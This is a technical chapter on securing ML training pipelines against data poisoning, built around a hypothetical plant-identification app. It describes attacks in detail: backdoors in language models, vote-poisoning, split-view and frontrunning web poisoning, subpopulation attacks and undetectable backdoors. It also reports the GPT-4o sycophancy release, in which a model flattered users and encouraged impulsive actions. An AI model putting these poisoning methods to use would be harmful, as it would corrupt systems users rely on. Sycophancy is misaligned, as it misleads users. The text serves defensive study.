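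The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A limit stated as a percentage would therefore have had to shrink as the training text grew.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data had little effect.

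The study covers narrow backdoors with a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and it includes no votes or preference pairs. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the full process that turns a model into a product, and they found that further clean training can slowly weaken one. Their figure of 250 is a reason not to judge poisoning risk by percentages, but these gaps mean it cannot be treated as a safe limit for a feedback pipeline.

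Whether honest data contradict the poison could explain both the drift results and the trigger results. Every honest web request pulls on the detector's centre, so the attacker's share of requests limits how far the attacker can move it. Honest documents never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken what the model learns from the poisoned ones. The fake-news test falls between these cases, where five times as many ordinary votes cut the poisoned share from 33% to 9% but reduced false answers only from 85% to 73%.

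Suppose the plant company adds an assistant that answers written questions and tunes it each week on users' votes. It limits the attacker to 1% of the votes, and 250 poisoned votes are enough to plant a false claim about hemlock:

| Votes used each week | Poisoned votes that a 1% limit allows | Share at which the attacker has 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.25% |
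| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.025% |

The 1% limit is adequate for the small service but useless for the large one. The company could train each week on a random sample of 10,000 votes, however many it receives, which would keep the expected number of poisoned votes in each sample at 100. But after three weeks, the model would have trained on about 300 poisoned votes. The claim therefore needs limits on both the number of records over a stated period and the attacker's share of the votes about each poisonous plant.

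### Controls on the feedback channel

Each of these controls makes a step of the attack harder, but Hilel and colleagues did not test defences, so the company would have to run the coin-flip attack against its own pipeline to find out how well the controls work.

**Quotas per account.** If the company uses at most five votes a week from each account, one account needs 50 weeks to supply 250 votes, while 50 accounts need one week. With a yearly quota of 20 votes per account, an attacker would need 13 accounts to finish within a year. But the attacker in the company's top claim controls 5,000 phones, and one vote from each would supply 20 times what the attack needs. Quotas therefore depend on the checks that stop one person from opening many accounts.

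**Delay before use.** Holding votes for two weeks gives the company time to find fake accounts and delete their votes before training. It also slows an attacker who learns from each release. At Composer's fastest pace, a two-week delay cuts the attacker's attempts from 33 a week to about 26 a year. However, the model also learns more slowly from honest users. A delay helps only if somebody examines the held data, for example by measuring how often the current model disagrees with the new votes on each plant.

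**Deduplication.** The coin-flip attack produces hundreds of records with nearly the same prompt and answer. The company can group similar records and limit how many it uses from each group. With a limit of ten, the attacker has to reword the claim enough to spread 250 votes over at least 25 groups. The limit also removes honest feedback, since only ten corrections would count if 500 people corrected the same mistake about hemlock. The company could have a botanist review large groups of records instead of discarding them.

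**Separating ratings from prompts.** The attack works because the same person dictates the answer through the prompt and then rates it. The company could ignore votes on answers that mostly repeat text from the user's prompt. This would catch the published attack, but it would also discard votes on some honest requests to edit or shorten a passage. A stricter rule would let users rate only answers to questions that someone else wrote, such as questions prepared by the company.

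Under the stricter rule, the attacker has to wait for the model to make the false claim unprompted. If it does so once in 1,000 answers, the attacker needs about 250,000 answers to collect 250 thumbs-up, compared with about 500 when a coin flip produces the claim half the time. The attacker can still give a thumbs-down to every correct answer about hemlock. Honest votes on the same question counteract this, so the attacker's share of those votes matters again, and the company can measure how many honest votes each question receives.

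## Provenance, lineage and signed artifacts

The controls on the plant assistant's votes depend on the company's records being accurate. A quota works only if the company knows which account sent each vote, and a two-week delay is useless if someone can alter the votes during that time. After an attack, the company also has to work out which votes went into which model. It therefore needs provenance (records of where data came from) and lineage (records of which data and code produced which model).

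### What a signature shows

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A company that stores a photograph's hash can check years later whether the photograph has changed.

An attacker who can replace both the photograph and its hash would pass this check. A digital signature prevents this. The signer computes it from the file's hash with a private key, like the one an attested phone uses, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it.

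Suppose a user asks the assistant whether hemlock is edible. The assistant answers that it is poisonous, the user gives a thumbs-down, and the app signs the vote. The company might want to make three claims about it:

| Claim | What the signature contributes | What could still make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the vote since the app signed it | The signature fits the stored vote | Someone stole the key and signed an altered vote |
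| The vote came from a particular phone | A certificate links the key to that phone | The certificate is false, or malware controls the phone |
| The vote is right about hemlock | Nothing | The user lied or made a mistake |

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, makes the same distinction for signed metadata on media files. The metadata can show a file's origin and edits but can't establish "whether a piece of content is 'true'". The company has to ask a botanist whether the vote is right.

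### One vote, from phone to release

The company could record the vote's path like this:

| Step | What the company records | What gets a hash | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user votes | The question, answer, vote, account, time and version of the model that answered | The whole record | The app, with the phone's attested key |
| The server stores the vote | The arrival time and the result of the signature check | The log entry | The server |
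| A program removes a person's name from the question | The program's version and the hash of the old record | The new record | The program, or the employee who made the change |
| The company draws its weekly sample | The hashes of 10,000 votes and the rule that selected them | The list | The data pipeline |
| The company trains the model | The hashes of the list, the starting model, the code and the settings | The new model | The training platform |
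| The company releases the model | The test results and the name of the person who approved them | Every file in the release | The release team |

Investigators can trace this record backward or forward. Each week's model starts from the previous one, so a bad vote in week 3 is part of the lineage of every later model, and the company has to check all of those models.

The NSA guidance recommends that whoever changes a record sign the change, and that the database store permanent changes as new entries. It also recommends that the operator check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the operator should abort the run and audit the whole database.

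The guidance also calls for an append-only log. One way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ eₜ)

Here eₜ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If an administrator alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The administrator could recompute them all, so the company should send the latest hash to an outside auditor each week. A rewritten log would then not match the auditor's copy. This doesn't stop the administrator from writing a false entry in the first place.

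### Attesting the training run

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for recording how a platform built a piece of software. The platform issues an attestation, a signed statement about a file. SLSA attestations usually follow a format from the open-source project in-toto, with fields for the file's hash, the type of claim and the details of the claim. In SLSA, these details include the build platform, the source code and the build settings.

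SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the platform built the software exists | Mistakes, since anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Builds can't influence one another or reach the signing key | Tampering during the build |

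The specification covers software, but a training run has a similar structure. It takes in data, code and a starting model and produces a new model.

In May 2026, attackers exploited the gap between levels 2 and 3 to publish malicious versions of TanStack, a widely used set of JavaScript libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes three steps:

1. The attackers proposed a code change, and an unsafe setting let their code run with the trusted project's permissions.
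2. That code planted files in a cache that the project's release process later read.
3. During a release, the planted code copied a login token from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious files across 42 packages.

All the packages had valid attestations that named the correct project, platform and release process. Several reports said the attestations met level 3, but SLSA's maintainers reply that the platform met only level 2 and that level 3 isolation would have blocked the poisoned cache. They also note that the release runs had failed. An alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

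Isolation would not have been enough in a second case. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that in June 2026 attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to insert code without review. At least 32 packages went out with accurate provenance because the official pipeline had built them.

An experimental training job can poison a release if it can write to the cache of processed votes that the weekly release job reads. Even a perfectly isolated platform can accurately attest that it trained a model on 10,000 listed votes, 250 of which are poisoned.

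### Signing the model and listing its ingredients

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing finished models. The signer lists the hash of every file in the model, including its parameters and configuration, and signs the list. Signers can use their own keys, a company certificate or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to a login identity. With Sigstore, the person checking the model specifies which identity they expect, because a valid signature from an unknown signer gives little assurance.

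The list can also include datasets. But a signature over a model and a dataset together shows only that someone signed both, and the model may have learned from other data. When Maruseac and colleagues wrote, details of training data were still a planned addition to the format. Google (2025) plans to extend signing to datasets and expects that tamper-proof records could automate much of the response to a compromise.

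A bill of materials is a broader list of a system's components. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for an AI system's bill of materials, divided into seven groups. The entry for a model includes its hash and its lineage, such as the earlier model that the developer fine-tuned. Another group covers the identity and provenance of datasets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. Whoever writes the bill of materials should also sign it.

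A signed list can still be wrong if its author wrote the lineage from memory. In a draft proposal for an internet standard, Sharif criticises the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, for documenting lineage without any cryptographic check. The plant company could fill in the list from its training attestations. It would need a new list, with the previous model's hash, for each of its 52 releases a year.

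### Changed pages and timed edits

The company probably didn't train the assistant's starting model. If that model was trained on web data, the company's records don't cover most of the data behind its product. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could poison such data.

Some image datasets are only an index of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. The pictures can change even though the index stays the same. When the registration of a web domain lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They found that an attacker could often buy control of at least 0.01% of a dataset's images for $60 a year.

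"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes a test of whether anyone would download images from lapsed domains after a new owner took them over. The researchers bought six such domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million and trained a model on the result. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also looked for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

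A content hash stops this attack. The maintainer publishes the SHA-256 hash of each picture, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include such hashes, but the protection can fail in practice. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Another release included hashes of the web addresses and captions but not the pictures.

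Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million pictures that one dataset indexed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, and either changes the hash. A perceptual hash tolerates such changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

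The second attack, frontrunning, depends on the timing of an edit. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its English articles twice a month, and it copies them in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore insert a false statement shortly before an article is copied, leaving volunteers too little time to remove it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. They made no edits themselves.

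A hash doesn't help here, because the false statement is already in the copy when Wikipedia publishes it. Wikipedia could reduce the risk by changing when it copies articles and when it releases the copies. If it copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, about 89.5% would be safe from an edit that volunteers remove after 2.5 hours, the average time. It could also hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors, which would catch about 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually revert, up from 50% after five minutes. The plant company's two-week delay on votes works the same way, and both delays are weak against false statements that look plausible.

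| Attack | Does a content hash stop it? |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces a picture after the maintainer hashed it | Yes, if the download program checks |
| Someone edits an article just before the copy | No |
| Someone publishes a false page and leaves it up | No |
| A maintainer gives some users a different index with matching hashes | No, but users could compare hashes in a public log |
| A user casts a dishonest vote | No |

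### Where lineage stops in federated learning

In the photograph-recognition part of the plant app, lineage can be traced back only as far as the phone, because the training pictures never leave it. The server can still keep a signed log of updates. For each update, the log records the phone's signature, the model version the update started from, its hash and its weight in the average. For each round, the log records the aggregation code version and the hash of the resulting model.

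If the server also keeps the updates themselves, an auditor can rerun the aggregation and compare the new model's hash with the logged one. The hashes should match if the server fixes the order of its calculations, since rounding can depend on order. A match is direct evidence for one of the seven premises, that the server runs the aggregation rule in the proof, but it gives no information about the pictures.

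A hospital can also hash its list of training records, sign the hash and send it with the update. A visiting auditor can later check that the records match the hash and recompute the update from them. A hospital that trained on falsified records would pass both checks, so the audit against original patient files is still necessary. The method isn't practical for phones, because their owners delete photographs that an auditor would need.

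With secure aggregation, the log can narrow a problem down to a cohort of 100 phones but not to one of them.

### Tracing a bad output

Suppose a user reports that the app calls hemlock harmless when a blue coin lies beside it. The company has kept a year of weekly releases, so it can use binary search to find the first bad one. Six tests are enough for 52 releases, if the backdoor never faded and came back. That release followed seven training rounds with 700 updates.

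For the linear hemlock detector, the company can calculate what each update did. When the server uses a plain or clipped average of n updates, client k changed the total for photograph x by

(1/n) Δₖ · x

where Δₖ is the update after any clipping. In the clipping example, with n = 100, each malicious phone lowered the total for a photograph with a coin by 0.1. The noise in an honest phone's update typically changed it by about 0.0001. The attack was hard to see while nobody knew the trigger, but with one bad photograph the company can rank all 700 updates in seconds.

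For a neural network, this calculation is only approximate, because an update's effect depends on the training that follows. A high rank also doesn't prove malice. In a hospital federation, for example, the specialist centre would rank highly for any unusual output about its rare disease.

Central training requires a different method because the operator has training records instead of model updates. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues developed one in *Poison Forensics* (2022), which groups the records by their effect on the model's parameters, then tests whether the bad output depends on each group. It discards the groups that the output doesn't depend on and repeats until a small set of suspect records remains. *UTrace* (2024) addresses the same task for organisations that train together on private data.

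### Rolling back and removing the poison

The quickest response is to restore an earlier release, but the company then loses whatever the model has since learned from honest users. The earlier release may also contain dormant poison of the kind Sanderson and colleagues found, which strengthens a later attack. The company should therefore return to a release from before the suspects first contributed, which may be much older than the first release that failed the test.

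The company can then retrain without the suspects' data, but this works only if it has found nearly all of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that any poisoned records the operator misses will put the trigger back into the new model. If an attacker planted 1,000 poisoned documents and the company found 70% of them, the remaining 300 would exceed the 250 that were enough for the attack by Souly and colleagues. The company would have to find 90% to get down to 100, the number at which that attack failed.

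Retraining a federated model is slow because the clients have to compute everything again. *FedRecover* (2022) avoids much of this work by using the update log. The server restarts training without the malicious clients and estimates each remaining client's updates from how its logged updates changed as the model changed, much as FLDetector does. The server rarely has to contact the clients, and asks for real updates only in some rounds to correct the estimates.

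The paper's theory and experiments support the use of the log, but they don't establish how well the method works against attackers who plan for detection and recovery. The method also suits hospitals better than phones. A phone that takes part once in 1,000 days has at most one logged update, which isn't enough to estimate how its updates change.

Approximate unlearning takes even less computation. The operator adjusts the finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen certain records. Evidence that this removes poison is weak. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) cites a paper titled *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. *MUBox* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR10 images with up to 5,000 poisoned examples. Some methods worked, but success varied widely with the type of attack and its setting. The tests also gave the methods a complete list of the poisoned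 examples, which a real operator rarely has.

Schoepf and Foster designed their unlearning method for cases where only some of the poisoned records have been identified. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on. An attacker can also target the unlearning process. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes poisoned records that make the approximation error so large that deleting them triggers the full retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. The plant company should therefore treat unlearning as a stopgap and test the resulting model for the known trigger, as it would test any new model.

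### Retention periods and rollback tests

All of these responses depend on which records the company has kept. If it deletes votes after 90 days and discovers a backdoor after 180, it can't trace the backdoor to the votes that caused it. The company should therefore state in its assurance argument how long it keeps each kind of record and why that is long enough.

| Record | Size per year | What the company loses by deleting it |
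|---|---|---|
| Weekly releases, 10 megabytes each | 0.5 gigabytes | A safe version to return to |
| Daily updates from 100 phones | 365 gigabytes | Tracing to individual phones, and replaying the aggregation |
| Log entries and hashes | Far less than the updates | Evidence that the other records are genuine |

The top claim covers a year, so a sensible minimum is to keep records for a year plus the time needed to investigate. Kloft and Laskov's attack on the anomaly detector was gradual by design, and detecting a change that has built up slowly over months requires a baseline from before it began. An operator might not have that baseline if they relied on the NSA guidance, which suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones an attack, and so kept only a few weeks of records.

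Shorter retention periods better protect privacy, because an update can reveal something about a user's photographs. The company can delete an update's contents and keep its hash with a signed note of the deletion. The log still passes its checks, but nobody can rank or replay that update. Any claim that the company can trace a bad output should therefore expire on the date the contents are deleted.

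The company also needs evidence that recovery works. It could run a drill twice a year on a copy of the system. Testers plant a backdoor through phones that only they know about, let several releases pass and then report one bad photograph. The staff have to restore a safe release, name the responsible phones and retrain without them. The testers measure:

- how long the bad model stayed in service after the report;
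- whether the restored files match their signed hashes;
- how many of the planted phones the staff found, and how many honest ones they blamed;
- whether the trigger still works on the restored and retrained models.

Drills can also reveal ordinary faults, such as an old model that the current version of the app can't load. Offline phones are another problem. If 8% of the 100,000 phones haven't installed the safe release after a week, 8,000 users may still see the wrong answer about hemlock. The restoration time in the argument should therefore run until the bad model is gone from users' phones, not just until the company publishes its replacement.

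## Acceptance tests before a retrained model is promoted

A promotion gate is the set of tests that a retrained model must pass before it replaces the one in service. It should stop a bad release from going out, whereas records and drills help the plant company recover from one.

### Five steps from training to release

For the plant app, a typical weekly gate would work like this:

1. **Held-out test.** The company runs the new model on 10,000 labelled photographs that played no part in training.
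2. **Comparison.** It compares the result with the accuracy of the model in service, and rejects the new model if it is more than 0.5 percentage points worse.
3. **Shadow running.** Phones run both models, show users only the old model's answers, and report how often the two disagree.
4. **Limited release.** A thousand phones switch to the new model for a week, and the company compares their users' corrections and complaints with everyone else's.
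5. **Full release.** The other phones switch, and the company keeps the old version ready.

Suppose the model in service is 90% accurate, so a new one needs a score of at least 89.5%. The score varies by chance with the photographs in the test, and its standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 points

The tolerance is therefore less than two standard errors wide.

| True accuracy of the new model | Chance of passing |
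|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 89.5% | 50% |
| 89% | 5.5% |
| 88% | About 2 in a million |

The test reliably catches broad losses of accuracy. It would catch all of the untargeted attacks that took a model from over 80% accuracy to below 10%. But those attacks would still stop the app from learning, because the company would reject every new model. Even without an attack, the test would reject a model as good as the old one between two and three times a year.

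### Inputs that barely affect the average

As with the green-car backdoor, an attack that changes the answer on 0.1% of inputs barely affects the overall score, lowering it by at most about 0.1 points, a third of the standard error. To detect such a drop 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company would need about 970,000 labelled photographs. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system that lets developers write pass conditions with stated error probabilities, and it treats the labelling effort as a practical problem.

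Only one photograph in 10,000 shows hemlock, so the test includes one hemlock picture on average and none 37% of the time. If the attacker targets a single input, such as one particular photograph, the test will almost never include it.

Random testing is even less useful against a well-hidden trigger. In a construction from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the attacker keeps a secret signing key, and the model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid digital signature. Finding such an input without the key amounts to forging a signature, so no efficient test that only queries the model can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to testers who can read the model's weights, if the attacker first scrambles the network with a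 cryptographic technique called obfuscation. These results show that the company can't promise to find every backdoor by testing more photographs, but they don't show that a phone could plant such a trigger through its updates, because in both constructions the attacker builds the model.

### Losses that pass week after week

Small losses add up if the company compares each new model only with the previous one, as the earlier example with 52 releases showed. If each week's poisoning lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, about 75% of the new models pass this gate. After a year, the company has promoted about 39 of them and accuracy has fallen by almost 12 points.

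If the company always compares with the original 90%, the losses can't add up this way. The first poisoned model, at 89.7%, still has a 75% chance of passing, but the third, at 89.1%, has only about 10%. The attacker can keep trying, though. A model that is 89% accurate has a 5.5% chance of passing each week, which gives it about a 95% chance of passing at least once in 52 independent tests. The 0.5-point tolerance therefore limits the loss to about one point in practice. A model at 88% would pass about once in 10,000 years of weekly tests.

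In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem for diagnostic software. Drug researchers call it bio-creep and can face it when they compare each new drug with the last. The simulated software was scored on sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than five points and at least one rose.

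In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two scores swapped roles with each update, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final approved model over 50 runs.

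| What an update has to match | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every model approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing each new model only with the last approved one lost about seven points under steady decline. A fixed baseline prevented most of that loss but did worse in the second simulation, because the app had improved so much that a new model could match the first one and still be far worse than the model in service. The plant company should therefore compare each new model with its best earlier release, raising the baseline as the app improves.

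Seasonal changes complicate acceptance testing. Feng and colleagues also simulated proposed models that were worse on average but looked better at certain times. In those simulations, even the policy requiring new models to match every approved one averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for controlling errors over repeated tests assume the data don't change. The company can reduce the problem by including photographs from every season in each week's test.

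### Poisoning one group of inputs

An attacker doesn't need a trigger to stay within the tolerance. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduced attacks on a natural group of inputs, such as photographs of one kind of car. The attacker needs some data like the victim's, but not the victim's own data or model:

1. The attacker trains a model on its own data and groups the examples by how that model represents them internally. The main experiments used 100 groups.
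2. It picks a group that the model can easily separate from the rest.
3. It copies examples from that group, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data.

On CIFAR-10, 126 mislabelled pictures in a training set of about 25,000 raised the error rate on one group by about 74 percentage points. The next table shows how much the attack reduced performance outside the targeted group when the attacker added as many examples as the group already had. Each row averages the five most affected groups, each attacked separately.

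| Task | Parts of the model trained | Accuracy lost in the group | Accuracy lost on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | All | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Faces | All | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Faces | Last layer | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Film reviews | All | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Film reviews | Last layers | 2.9 | None |

A tolerance of 0.5 points would probably have stopped the attacks in the top two rows because they also damaged the rest of the model, even though Jagielski and colleagues call the attacks extremely stealthy. The weaker attacks are likely to pass. On film reviews, doubling the poison raised the error rate on one group by 20 points, while the model with only its last layers trained lost at most 0.16 points on everything else.

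They also proved that a learning algorithm can't resist these attacks if it decides how to treat each group from that group's data alone. With n training examples in k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k examples. If an attacker adds that many false ones to it, the algorithm has at most an even chance of reaching the answer it would have reached without them. With 100,000 photographs of 2,000 species, 50 false photographs are enough to do this to the rarest species.

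Neural networks may not fit this description exactly, and none of the attacked groups in the experiments fell to 0% accuracy. The proof also covers only defences without human input. Filtering the training data gave mixed results. Activation clustering found every poisoned face picture, but it also removed a quarter of the training set, and the damage to the group fell only from 22 to 19 points. Another method, TRIM, discards the examples that the model fits worst. It eliminated the damage to one group of faces but slightly increased it for another. If poisoned examples already dominate a group, the genuine ones fit worst and TRIM discards them.

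Jagielski and colleagues suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set as a possible remedy. To build one, the developer has to know which groups an attacker might target. The plant company has a list of 30 poisonous plants, which is a better starting point than most developers have.

### Letting clients vote on the new model

Clients have varied data that the company never sees, so they can also test the model. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), the server sends each new shared model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with recently accepted versions. Each client uses its own data to calculate how the error rate for each class changed from one version to the next. If the latest change looks unlike the earlier ones, the client votes to reject the model, and the server discards it if enough clients do so. Clients inspect only the combined model, so the method works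 with secure aggregation.

Andreina and colleagues tested a check in which clients vote on whether to reject each new model, against a single client that replaced the shared model with a backdoored one. On CIFAR-10, with 20 past versions for comparison and five votes needed to reject, the clients caught every backdoored model and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean ones. A server running the same check alone wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. Each setting had at most 15 backdoored models, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 18%.

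The number of past model versions matters a lot. The clients missed every attack on the FEMNIST handwriting data with ten versions, and 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 in one setting with 30.

Another test used an attacker who knows the method, runs the same check on its own data and sends only updates that pass. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of three settings. The clients alone missed 11% in one setting, and the clients and server together missed none. These percentages look like counts out of nine, which is too few to rank the three arrangements. The attack is difficult because the attacker can't see the honest clients' data and so can't tell how they will vote.

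Attackers can also vote. Andreina and colleagues estimate that up to half of the honest voters may misjudge a poisoned model because they have too little relevant data, in which case a panel of ten can tolerate three malicious voters. If 5% of the plant app's phones are malicious, a panel of ten will include more than three of them about once in 1,000 votes. With weekly votes, there is a 5% chance of this happening in a given year, so the company would need a larger panel.

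Hemlock is a harder problem because ten phones with 20 photographs each have, together, only a 2% chance of including a hemlock picture. In the experiments, the voters had no examples of the backdoor either. They caught it because replacing the whole model also disturbed its answers on other classes. A slower attack that changed little except the hemlock label would leave fewer such signs. Once the server accepts a poisoned model, that model becomes part of the history used to judge the next one.

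In a federation of hospitals, the specialist centre might be the only voter able to detect poisoning that affects its rare disease, but its vote would fall short of the five needed. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), clients instead examine each other's individual models inside protected hardware, with a step to filter out manipulated votes. Voters can then identify a poisoned contribution, but clients need suitable hardware.

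### A bad release without an attacker

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a model can pass its acceptance tests and still be unfit for release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check: automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage.

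The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI launched the model based on the user trial.

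OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

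The user trial gave weak evidence because it measured some of the same reactions that the update had trained the model to produce. An attacker with many accounts could poison the plant assistant's training votes and then rate the resulting model highly in the limited release. The expert testers' doubts depended less on the training signal. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over such doubts, even when user trials look good, and will add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

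### Making the gate harder to pass

The company can test directly for the failures it most wants to prevent. Suppose it collects 300 new photographs of each of the 30 poisonous plants and rejects any model that calls more than three photographs of one species harmless. A model that calls 5% of hemlock photographs harmless would make 15 such errors on average and would pass about 0.016% of the time. Even if the attacker got such a model to this test every week, the chance that one passed within a year would be about 0.85%, which is below the 1% limit in the company's top claim.

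Tests this strict can also reject good models. An unpoisoned model that classifies 0.5% of photographs of each poisonous plant as harmless will fail at least one of the 30 tests in about 87% of weeks. At 0.1%, it will fail in less than 1% of weeks. The company may therefore have to improve the app's accuracy on poisonous plants before it can use these tests.

The calculation also assumes the attacker can't adapt to the test photographs. An attacker who knows them can train the model to recognise those 300 pictures of hemlock and mislabel others. Keeping the photographs secret helps, but each release still shows the attacker what was good enough to pass. Replacing all 9,000 every week would take about 300 hours at two minutes each. The company could instead replace some each week and check whether models do worse on the new ones, which would suggest that an attacker has learned the old ones.

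The company can also compare the new model with one trained without recent contributions. This is easiest for the plant assistant. The company trains two copies of the same starting model, one with the latest week's votes and one without, then asks both the same questions about poisonous plants. For photographs, it can run the previous release and the new one on a million unlabelled pictures and list where they disagree. About 100 of those pictures would show hemlock, so if most of them changed from poisonous to harmless, a botanist would only have to check a short list. Poisoned contributions from earlier weeks would have affected both models, so these comparisons wouldn't reveal them.

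Leaving out a whole group of contributors, such as phones registered in the past year, would help detect poisoning from further back in training. It would also help test the part of the top claim that compares the app with a model trained without the attacker. If honest training would have raised accuracy to 92% but poisoning held it at 90%, the model would match every earlier release and still violate that claim.

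Watching the model after release is a weak check. If the 1,000 phones in the limited release each take one photograph a day, they produce 7,000 in a week, and there is an even chance that none of them shows hemlock. After full release, users would photograph hemlock about ten times a day, but someone who believes the wrong answer has no reason to report it. Paid testers who photograph known poisonous plants would warn the company sooner.

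With the tests by species and the fixed baseline in place, the strongest claim that the gate supports is roughly this:

In any year, there is less than a 1% chance that the company promotes a model that, on photographs like those in the tests, either is at least 2 percentage points less accurate than the 90% baseline or labels as harmless more than 5% of photographs of any one of the 30 listed plants.

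The claim holds no matter how many phones the attacker controls, as long as the test photographs stay secret and clean and the company releases the same model it tested. It does not cover hemlock beside a blue coin or a poisonous plant that isn't on the list.
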